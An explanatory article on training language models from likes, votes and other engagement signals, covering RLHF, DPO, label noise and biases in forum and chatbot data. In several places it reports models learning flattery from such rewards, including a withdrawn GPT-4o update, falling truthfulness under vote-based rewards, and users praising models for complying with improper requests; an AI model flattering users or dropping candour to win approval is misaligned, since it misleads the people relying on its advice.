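# Training Language Models on Likes and Other Noisy Engagement Signals

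## What does it mean to train a language model on likes?

Training a language model on likes means treating users' reactions as evidence of which responses are good, and adjusting the model to produce more of them. Likes are one kind of engagement signal, as are other records of user behaviour such as a reply, a click on "regenerate" or a return visit the next day. Chat products collect huge numbers of these signals at almost no cost, but the signals are unreliable because people tap a button, or don't, for many reasons that have little to do with how good the answer was.

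Suppose users ask a chatbot to comment on a cover letter for a job. A candid answer names two weak paragraphs and offers rewrites. Of 10,000 people who receive this kind of answer, 30 tap the like button, and the other 9,970 read it, perhaps copy a sentence, and leave. A warm answer praises the letter and changes only a comma, and 50 users in 10,000 like it. These figures are invented, but real reactions can be rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. A developer who has only these records must decide how to interpret the 9,970 users who didn't react, and whether the warm answer is better.

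### From judgments to a trained model

Likes feed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that researchers designed for more careful judgments. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF has become an important tool for deploying recent systems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set the template in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

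The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts. The model then generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and hired labellers ranked them. In the cover-letter case, a labeller would see the candid and warm answers together and pick one. The resulting preference label consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

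Next, the developer fits a reward model to these labels. This is usually a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

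If the candid answer scores 1 and the warm answer 0, the model predicts that people will choose the candid one 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

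With the scores above, a vote for the candid answer produces a loss of 0.31, and a vote for the warm answer produces a loss of 1.31. The Bradley–Terry model therefore allows for some disagreement, mostly between responses of nearly equal quality, but it has no separate term for users who tap the wrong button.

A like usually comes without a second response to compare. Developers then train a classifier that predicts whether the reaction will occur. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, use the pairwise loss for annotators' choices and the binary cross-entropy loss for users' reactions. With $s=1$ for a liked response, $s=0$ for an ignored one and $u(x,y)$ for the classifier's raw output, the latter is

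$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big].$$

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of likes, which here is 0.3% for the candid answer and 0.5% for the warm one. The classifier can therefore predict likes very well and still rank the worse advice higher.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name of policy, to produce responses that score well. InstructGPT's makers used about 31,000 further prompts and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

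$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting one. The KL penalty limits this movement because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

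The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For a given reward the best policy has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and it shows how strongly training can magnify a small difference in score. Suppose the starting model gives the candid and the warm answer equally often, and the warm answer scores one point higher. With $\beta=1$ the trained policy gives the warm answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$ it does so 98% of the time. If that one point came from an error in the labels, the policy has turned a modest error into a near-universal habit.

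Developers now repeat these steps and combine them with other methods. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and much of that training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers still depend on human reactions for requests such as reviewing a cover letter, because no program can check whether the comments were helpful.

### Best-of-N sampling and DPO

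A reward model can improve responses without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the language model's weights untouched. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winners, the method becomes rejection sampling. Even without fine-tuning, selection can change the output substantially. If one answer in five is warm, and the reward model always scores warm answers above candid ones, then the best of four responses is warm 59% of the time and the best of sixteen 97% of the time.

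Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact form of the best policy and solve it for the reward. Write $h(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability. For the best policy, the reward equals $\beta\,h(x,y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the authors insert the expression into the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point:

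$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\,]\big).$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the current policy ranks in the opposite order to the label. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning does slightly better, but many well-known models have used DPO because it is much simpler to run. However, DPO needs both a chosen and a rejected response, so it can't use a single answer on its own, even one with thirty likes.

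### Hired annotators and ordinary users

Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 contractors with a screening test, and they acknowledge that the resulting model reflects this group's stated preferences. Such labour is expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Such a contract involves detailed written instructions and weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer may throw away most of the early batches. Paying annotators lets the developer choose what to ask them. At Meta, Nie and colleagues show annotators a chatbot character's description, the conversation so far and alternative responses, then ask which response is more engaging and whether a response refuses without good reason or repeats a stock phrase.

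Users get no instructions, usually see only one response, and react when they feel like it. The hearts that Han and colleagues studied cluster in emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing, and often mark a friendly goodbye. Lambert mentions that practitioners haven't settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since this may reward flattery. With likes, the same person always does both, so someone who asks for comments on their own cover letter also judges those comments.

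Annotators are also an imperfect standard. Lambert lists their known biases towards long answers, certain formats and agreement with the reader. Han and colleagues turn to users mainly because annotators who follow a researcher's guidelines may not want what the public wants.

### The signals that developers record

| Signal | What the developer records | What makes it attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit vote | A thumb up or down on one response, or a choice between two shown side by side | Its direction is clear |
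| Emoji reaction | A heart or other symbol that the user adds to a message | It marks strong feeling |
| Regeneration | A request for another answer to the same prompt | It arises in ordinary use and yields a second response |
| Continuation | A further message, within ten minutes in the definition of Nie and colleagues | Every response either gets one or doesn't |
| Retention | Later activity, such as use between days 8 and 14 in Han and colleagues | It lies close to the commercial goal |
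| Written complaint | Free text about the last response | It can explain what went wrong |

The content of a user's next message can also serve as a signal. *WildReward* (2026) grades a bare "Okay, next question" as neutral and reserves a higher grade for messages that build on the answer with evident enthusiasm.

Besides being cheap, these signals come from the product's users, on requests they actually make. They also concern the current model's responses, and Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained or a closely related one. Some reactions also correlate with outcomes that companies care about, such as retention. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up votes, the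 odds were 5% higher. These correlations may not be causal, since people inclined to enjoy a chatbot may both tap hearts and come back. Retention itself is a poor training label because it is hard to trace a visit next week to one answer today.

Meta's two teams gave user signals different amounts of weight. Han and colleagues trained a policy directly on predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues found user signals "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering" and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. Of the signals they tried, they kept only continuation and thumbs up, which they used just to select training examples.

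### Kinds of label noise

We can call a label wrong only if we have some idea of what it should have recorded. In the cover letter example, that might be the user's judgment of the comments after taking time to check them. We write $y$ for this true judgment and $\tilde{y}$ for the label in the data. Label noise is any difference between the two, and researchers classify it by what the probability of an error depends on.

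The simplest kind of label noise is symmetric. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines it as noise with the same probability of error for every example. With two possible labels, each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the noise rate. With $K$ labels, that probability is split equally among the $K-1$ wrong ones. Accidental taps in a side-by-side vote are close to symmetric noise.

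Under class-conditional noise, which the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls asymmetric, the error rate depends only on the true judgment. For likes, the two error rates are $\rho_+$, the chance that a good response gets no like, and $\rho_-$, the chance that a bad response gets one. If one satisfied user in 100 taps the button and one dissatisfied user in 1,000 does, then $\rho_+ = 0.99$ and $\rho_- = 0.001$. Almost every satisfied user leaves a wrong label, but the data are still usable because satisfied users are ten times as likely to tap the button as dissatisfied ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the general condition, $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$. If the sum is exactly 1, the label carries no information, and if it is greater than 1, bad responses are more likely to be liked than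 good ones.

Under instance-dependent noise, the risk of a wrong label can vary among good responses and among bad ones. The noise rates become functions $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$ of the example $x$, which for likes includes the prompt, the response and the user. Labels are wrong more often for hard questions than for easy ones. Users also like responses that praise their letters without improving them.

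### Random and systematic error

Whether more data will help depends instead on whether the errors lean in a consistent direction. Suppose the candid answer is better, and users vote between it and the warm one. In the first case, 30% of voters choose the warm answer through random error. In the second, 60% choose it because of its praise. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the wrong answer in each case.

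| Number of votes | Random error, 30% wrong | Systematic error, 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

Combining many votes reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Developers seldom collect 101 votes on the same pair, but fitting a reward model to thousands of comparable pairs has a similar effect. Random mistakes largely cancel out, while a consistent preference for praise remains. Because praise is easy to detect in text, the reward model can learn to score it highly in answers to medical or legal questions too. OpenAI had a failure of this kind in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model conspicuously flattering.

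Noise that depends on the instance need not be systematic in this sense. If voters err 40% of the time on hard comparisons and 5% of the time on easy ones, but don't lean towards any type of answer, more votes will still identify the better answer in both cases. A developer also can't tell from the overall noise rate whether the noise is systematic. If one pair in ten compares a flattering answer with a candid one, and 60% of those labels are wrong but only 5% of the rest are, the overall noise rate is 10.5%. That is about a third of the rate in the random case above, yet a reward model trained on this data will still learn to favour flattery. In related work on image classification, Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed under some patterns of instance-dependent noise but coped with other patterns at comparable rates.

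## How are votes and reactions turned into training labels?

To turn an upvote count or an unanswered message into a training label, a developer has to choose a rule for which responses count as good. Each rule depends on an assumption about why people voted, replied or left. If that assumption is consistently wrong in one direction, the labels will be biased.

### Pairs from vote totals

Forums often have several replies to one post, each with its own vote total. This suits methods that learn from pairs, such as DPO. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built such pairs at the AI company Anthropic from the public archive of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as

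$$\text{score} = \operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + a,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. The team then sampled two answers with different scores from each question and labelled the higher one as better, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

The logarithm makes the first few votes matter most. An answer needs 5 upvotes to score 3 and 22 to score 5. Acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. Because scores are rounded, answers with 11 and 21 upvotes tie and can't form a pair, while answers with 10 and 11 can. The label records only which answer in a pair scored higher, so a lead of 100 votes to 2 produces the same label as a lead of 11 to 10.

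Askell and colleagues used these labels only for a preliminary stage of training. They trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of labels for the task at hand. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the preliminary stage clearly helped models of more than about a billion parameters. It helped more when the model learned to label each answer in a pair as good or bad than when it learned to rank one above the other. The difference was about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The team's explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from votes conflicts with the ranking the later task requires, so the model has to unlearn it.

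The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023), which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built from Reddit, also accounts for when comments were posted. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted before the other. Longer exposure therefore can't explain its lead. (One line of the documentation reverses the order, but the explanation beside it and the time field in the data agree with this version.) The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

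This rule discards every pair that the earlier comment won, including those where the earlier comment was better. It may also introduce a bias, because the first comment under a post can appear in the data only as the rejected one, barring an exact tie in time. If people who answer first tend to write briefly, a reward model could learn to give brief answers lower scores because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

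A language model fine-tuned on SHP predicted the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of held-out pairs, but did poorly when the training and test subreddits had little in common. The dataset's makers suggest training on fewer pairs with larger score gaps. On the cooking forum, they got higher accuracy on most test pairs after keeping only training pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, with no more than five pairs per post. They warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that visible scores influence later voters.

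Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, were much stricter about keeping only large gaps. They wanted a small model that could help people write supportive replies on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. They took comments in the top 2% by score as chosen and those in the bottom 15% as rejected, and required a score difference of at least 15 points. More than 310,000 comments yielded 4,390 preference pairs. Some of these pairs don't compare two vote totals, because the team also paired the top two human comments with replies from its partly trained model and labelled the model's replies as rejected.

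That shortcut assumes that the human comments are better. In the team's survey, however, paid raters gave original Reddit comments an average of 2.9 for empathy and gave replies from the model trained on these pairs an average of 4.4. This makes the assumption look doubtful, though the survey didn't test it directly because it covered a later version of the model.

A developer can also keep the close votes and soften their labels. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the certain label with an estimated probability that the first response is better:

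$$\hat p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two vote counts, and the constant $c$ pulls the estimate towards one half when votes are few. With $c=1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and one of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. The training target is then a large difference in reward between the first pair of responses and almost none between the second pair.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if each vote is an independent choice between the two responses. Reddit votes don't work this way, because a reader can upvote both comments or never see one of them. So the 0.91 is better read as a measure of relative popularity than as the chance that someone who read both comments would prefer the first.

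In Cho and colleagues' tests on SHP, the benefit of soft labels depended heavily on the model. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, soft labels raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 52.9% to 53.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Ordinary DPO had made the responses of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model worse, and there soft labels raised the win rate from 42.1% to 51.8%.

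### Thresholds on a single comment

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) labels comments one at a time. Scott and Roberts collected about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. A comment counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to.

The comparison with the parent is meant to adjust for community size, since 40 votes is a high score in a small forum but not in a large one. But the threshold produces odd labels at the extremes. Reddit comments start with a score of 1, so a reply that nobody voted on would pass under a parent with a score of 2. A reply with a score of 300 would fail under a parent with a score of 1,000.

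Scott and Roberts fine-tuned a LLaMA model with a billion parameters to predict this label from the post, the parent comment, some neighbouring replies and the comment itself. It was right on 71% of held-out comments. They then used its predictions as the reward to train six models from the Falcon, LLaMA and Pythia families with PPO. They trained each model twice, once on prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit threads, with the same reward model both times. The table gives the results on a test of humour recognition, where guessing scores about 0.5, and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Higher scores are better on both tests.

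| Model | Humour: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts | TruthfulQA: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
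| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Scott and Roberts report statistically significant humour gains, but the largest is 2.9 percentage points and the best model is only slightly better than guessing. This is weak evidence that votes taught these models to be funny. Toxicity also fell in five of the six models with chat prompts.

Truthfulness falls more, and with chat prompts it falls in every model. Those models saw no Reddit text during this training, so the paper concludes that the reward itself conflicts with factual accuracy. A general loss of knowledge seems a less likely cause, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by at most three points.

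The paper's abstract describes a loss of factuality in all conditions, yet all three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit threads. Two of them ended with almost identical scores, although one is about 14 times the size of the other. Their output may have changed in a way that raised their scores but had little to do with truth.

Scott and Roberts also built a second reward model that took a comment's subreddit and posting time as additional inputs. It predicted votes better, raising the AUC (the chance that a random rewarding comment scores above a random unrewarding one) from 0.750 to 0.772. But it worked less well as a reward. Falcon-1B trained with it fell below its starting score on humour, and its toxicity score rose from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas training with the original reward model lowered toxicity to 0.041.

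This is probably because the forum and the hour help explain why a comment did well, but a language model can't change either by writing a better reply. A reward model that can rely on such clues probably learns less from the words. The comparison covered only two small models, and the other, Pythia-1B, gave mixed results. Still, it shows that accuracy in predicting votes is not enough to choose between reward models.

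### Engagement relative to a user's usual level

On social media, the size of an author's following affects engagement at least as obviously as the quality of a post. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, try to remove this effect from data on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They look for posts that link to the same news article, so that the topic stays constant, and compute

$$E = 9 \times \text{reposts} + 4 \times \text{replies} + \text{likes}.$$

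One way to normalise a post's engagement figure is to subtract the author's average over their last five posts with links. Suppose a well-known author usually gets 60 and now gets 67, while an obscure one usually gets 10 and now gets 25. The first post has the higher raw figure, but the second ranks higher after normalisation, with 15 against 7.

Subtracting an author's average engagement removes the difference in averages between authors but not the difference in spread. If engagement typically varies by 20% from post to post, an author who averages 1,000 will often land 200 above or below that, while one who averages 10 will differ by only 2. The highest and lowest labels will then come mostly from large accounts. An average of five posts is also unreliable. Authors with no earlier posts get a baseline of zero, so all their engagement counts as above normal.

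A newly generated post has no engagement yet, so the system scores it by comparing it with past posts. It multiplies the new post's similarity in meaning to each stored post by the stored post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, then takes the highest product as the reward. Taking the maximum makes the method sensitive to luck, because new posts can earn a high reward for resembling a single mediocre post on the same subject that happened to spread widely.

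Krishnan and Evans trained a model with half a billion parameters in this way and compared it with the original on six prompts. They describe the improvements as "qualitative observations rather than statistically validated claims". They left comparisons with other methods, tests of each component and human evaluation for later, and they didn't measure whether the generated posts attracted more engagement on Bluesky. There is therefore very little evidence so far that this proposed method of constructing labels works.

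### What users do next in a chat

A private chat has no vote totals, so developers look instead at what the user does after each response. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They defined three labels, which they call pseudo-labels because they stand in for a judgment that nobody made:

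- **Continuation.** A response is good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages. With $K=1$, any reply is enough.
- **No regeneration.** A response is good unless the user asks for another version of it.
- **Rating.** A response is good if the user gives it at least a chosen number of stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of responses.

The first two labels cost nothing and cover every response, so Chai could assemble 50 million partial conversations for training. Ratings are rarer and don't distinguish well between responses, since 84% of them were four stars. With a two-star threshold, fewer than 2% of rated responses count as bad.

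The continuation label depends heavily on the user. With $K=2$, a conversation with 100 chatbot responses produces 98 good labels and 2 bad ones, even if many of the responses were dull. A conversation with three responses produces one good label and two bad ones. Devoted users therefore supply most of the positive examples, and a reward model given the recent conversation can learn to recognise devoted users instead of good replies. The label also counts against a response that resolves the user's question, if the user then leaves. The absence of a regeneration is ambiguous too, because many people who dislike an answer rephrase their question or give up. Chai also combined the labels, counting a response as good only if the user continued and didn't regenerate it. In live tests, the choice of label affected both how long people talked and how many came back.

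The wording of a user's next message can be more informative than the fact that they replied, but most messages don't judge the response. In a sample of 10,000 from public chatbot logs, *WildReward* found no explicit feedback in about 82% of follow-up messages, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. It used a language model to sort follow-ups into five levels and then dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 labelled responses. The remaining levels are 1 for outright rejection, 2 for a correction, 3 for engaged follow-up and 4 for explicit satisfaction.

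These levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The reward model therefore estimates three probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{level} > k \mid x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the response scores 2.6. This scheme lets developers use large amounts of free text, but it adds the classifier's mistakes to the users' own.

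Clear feedback can also be wrong. Users often complain when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request, and taking the complaint at face value labels the refusal as bad. WildReward used a language model to find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, a reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which the model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97% to 72%. Han and colleagues had the same problem with heart reactions at Meta. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

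### Rare reactions and resampling

A classifier that predicts hearts or likes is trained on single responses, so it may not be able to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested this with existing preference pairs from annotators. They kept one response from each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these labels. It picked the preferred response about 3% less accurately than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This suggests that the label format works, but it doesn't test the quality of labels from hearts or likes, because every label in the experiment came from an annotator who had compared two responses.

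Rare reactions cause a different problem. When one message in 1,000 gets a heart, a classifier can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, and nearly all the computation goes into examples without one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in their training set of a million examples. This raises the probabilities that the classifier predicts, by an amount we can calculate.

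Imagine 100 million messages, of which 100,000 have a heart. To reach 10%, a developer can keep all of those and a random 900,000 of the 99.9 million others, or one in 111. Let $p$ be the real chance that a given response gets a heart, and $p'$ its chance within the resampled data. Since the developer has removed 110 of every 111 negative examples, the odds are 111 times higher:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 111 \times \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p') = \operatorname{logit}(p) + \log 111 \approx \operatorname{logit}(p) + 4.7.$$

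The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Repeating positive examples instead of dropping negative ones has the same effect on the odds. A well-fitted classifier learns $p'$, so we divide its odds by 111 to recover the real chance. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 in the resampled data and 1 to 111 in reality, which is a chance of about 0.9%. A score of 0.1 corresponds to the average chance of 0.1%. Meta's figures look like uncorrected scores, because the mean prediction for the baseline model's responses was 2.21%, although only about 0.1% of live messages received a heart.

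The correction doesn't change how responses rank, so best-of-N sampling picks the same response with or without it. Han and colleagues trained their policy on the best of four responses and used separate prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so their choice of the best response didn't depend on the scale. A developer who uses the logit itself as the reward doesn't need the correction either, because adding 4.7 to every score leaves the best policy unchanged.

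The scale of the predicted probability matters once a developer adds it to another reward. Suppose one response has a real chance of 0.1% of getting a heart and another has 0.9%. Their resampled scores are 0.1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.4, while the real chances differ by only 0.008. Suppose also that another reward model scores the first response 0.1 higher for helpfulness, and that the developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3. With resampled scores, the second response's advantage in hearts adds 0.12 to its reward, which outweighs the first response's 0.07 advantage in helpfulness. With corrected scores, the advantage in hearts adds only about 0.002, so the more helpful response gets the higher combined reward. Neither weighting is right in itself, but a developer needs to know which scale the scores are on to know how much influence the hearts have.

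Averaging resampled scores can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose every response from one model has a 0.2% chance of a heart, while one in ten responses from another has a 3% chance and the rest have a 0.01% chance. The second model would receive about 50% more hearts, but its mean resampled score is 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the first, because the resampled scale compresses differences near the top. A developer who compares whole models by their mean score, as Han and colleagues did before live tests, should therefore convert each score to a real probability before averaging.

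## Why does a like so often misjudge a response?

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, and those who do may want different things from everyone else. Voters also react to things other than quality, such as where an answer appeared on the page, how other people had voted, or the end of the conversation. Some of these influences cancel out over many votes, but others skew the total in one direction.

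### A small and unusual group of voters

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often people rate an AI system's responses at work. They sampled 372 developers at Google who regularly used a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks, these developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated only about 200 responses, or 0.6%. The researchers attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

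A product with millions of users still collects plenty of votes at that rate. The labels become misleading when people's willingness to vote is related to their opinions. Let $e$ be a user's propensity to vote, and let $y$ be 1 if that user prefers a given answer and 0 otherwise. The average opinion among voters is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{vote}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e\,y]}{\mathbb{E}[e]} = \mathbb{E}[y] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e,y)}{\mathbb{E}[e]}.$$

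The last term is the selection bias. Suppose one user in ten enjoys chatting for its own sake. These users vote 2% of the time, and 80% of them prefer the warm comments on a cover letter to the candid ones. Everyone else votes 0.1% of the time, and 30% of them do. Only 35% of all users prefer the warm comments, but those comments get 64% of the votes. The number of votes doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more votes doesn't reduce the bias. A developer who knew how often each group votes could correct for the bias.

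Some evidence suggests that the users who give praise are unusual. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats, LMSYS, from a website where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Praised prompts in LMSYS also scored lowest for quality, and many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. But in WildChat they scored highest for quality, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to demanding questions. The same signal can therefore be biased differently in different products.

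How users give feedback also matters. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' messages, about 7% were negative and 1% positive. A complaint can get the user a better answer, while praise usually gets them nothing. On Chai's companion app, by contrast, most star ratings were the maximum. Someone judging a chatbot by its users' complaints could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone judging it by star ratings.

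### Position and context

A forum reply can collect votes only from people who see it. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* estimated the effect of position by comparing the votes that stories received at each place in a randomly ordered list with the votes expected from their appeal alone. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. If 1,000 people see the top reply to a question and 2% upvote it, while 200 people see a lower reply and 6% upvote it, the top reply gets 20 votes and the lower one gets 12, even though the lower reply's readers were three times as likely to upvote it. If the forum sorts replies by score, the top reply then stays where it is and gains more votes.

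If forums showed replies in random order, errors caused by a reply's position would cancel out over many questions. But real forums don't, and the replies that reach the top early may share traits, such as having a well-known author or being short and quickly posted. A reward model can learn to favour those traits.

A chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, so position matters less. But developers who rely on behaviour instead of votes have to guess what the behaviour means. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a linked page counts as a sign of success. Below an AI summary, the same visit may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it answered well and made the reader curious about something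 else. The team collected satisfaction ratings for about 7,000 searches and trained a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting the rating. It predicted satisfaction better than the methods they compared it with. A fixed rule that counts every long visit as a success would mislabel many of these searches.

### Herding

Forum users can usually see a comment's score before they vote. A high score may therefore reflect a good comment or lucky early votes that later voters followed. Counting votes can't separate the two, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news-sharing site. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* describes the design. Between December 2010 and May 2011, the researchers gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments an artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942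 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone. The site's users, who didn't know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

An artificial upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. Comments given an artificial downvote ended with slightly higher scores than untouched comments, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

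An early upvote could work by changing people's opinions or by attracting voters who were already inclined to approve. The researchers could examine this because the same users voted many times, on comments from all three groups. Taylor's short account of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), reports little evidence that the artificial votes attracted a different type of voter. The share of upvotes did change within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The artificial votes also increased turnout, which raised scores because the site's users upvote more often than they downvote.

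A later experiment on Reddit posts found a smaller effect for upvotes and a lasting one for downvotes. Collins's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that a single upvote raised a post's score by 11% after four days, and a single downvote lowered it by 5%. So people may not tend to correct unfair downvotes on every site or for every kind of content.

A 25% increase affects some labelling rules more than others. Under the logarithmic formula that Anthropic's researchers applied to Stack Exchange, it adds about a third of a point to the score of an answer with many votes, which would change the rounded score roughly one time in three. A rule that accepts only pairs with a two-to-one difference is safer, because an average boost of this size can't turn a tie into a two-to-one lead.

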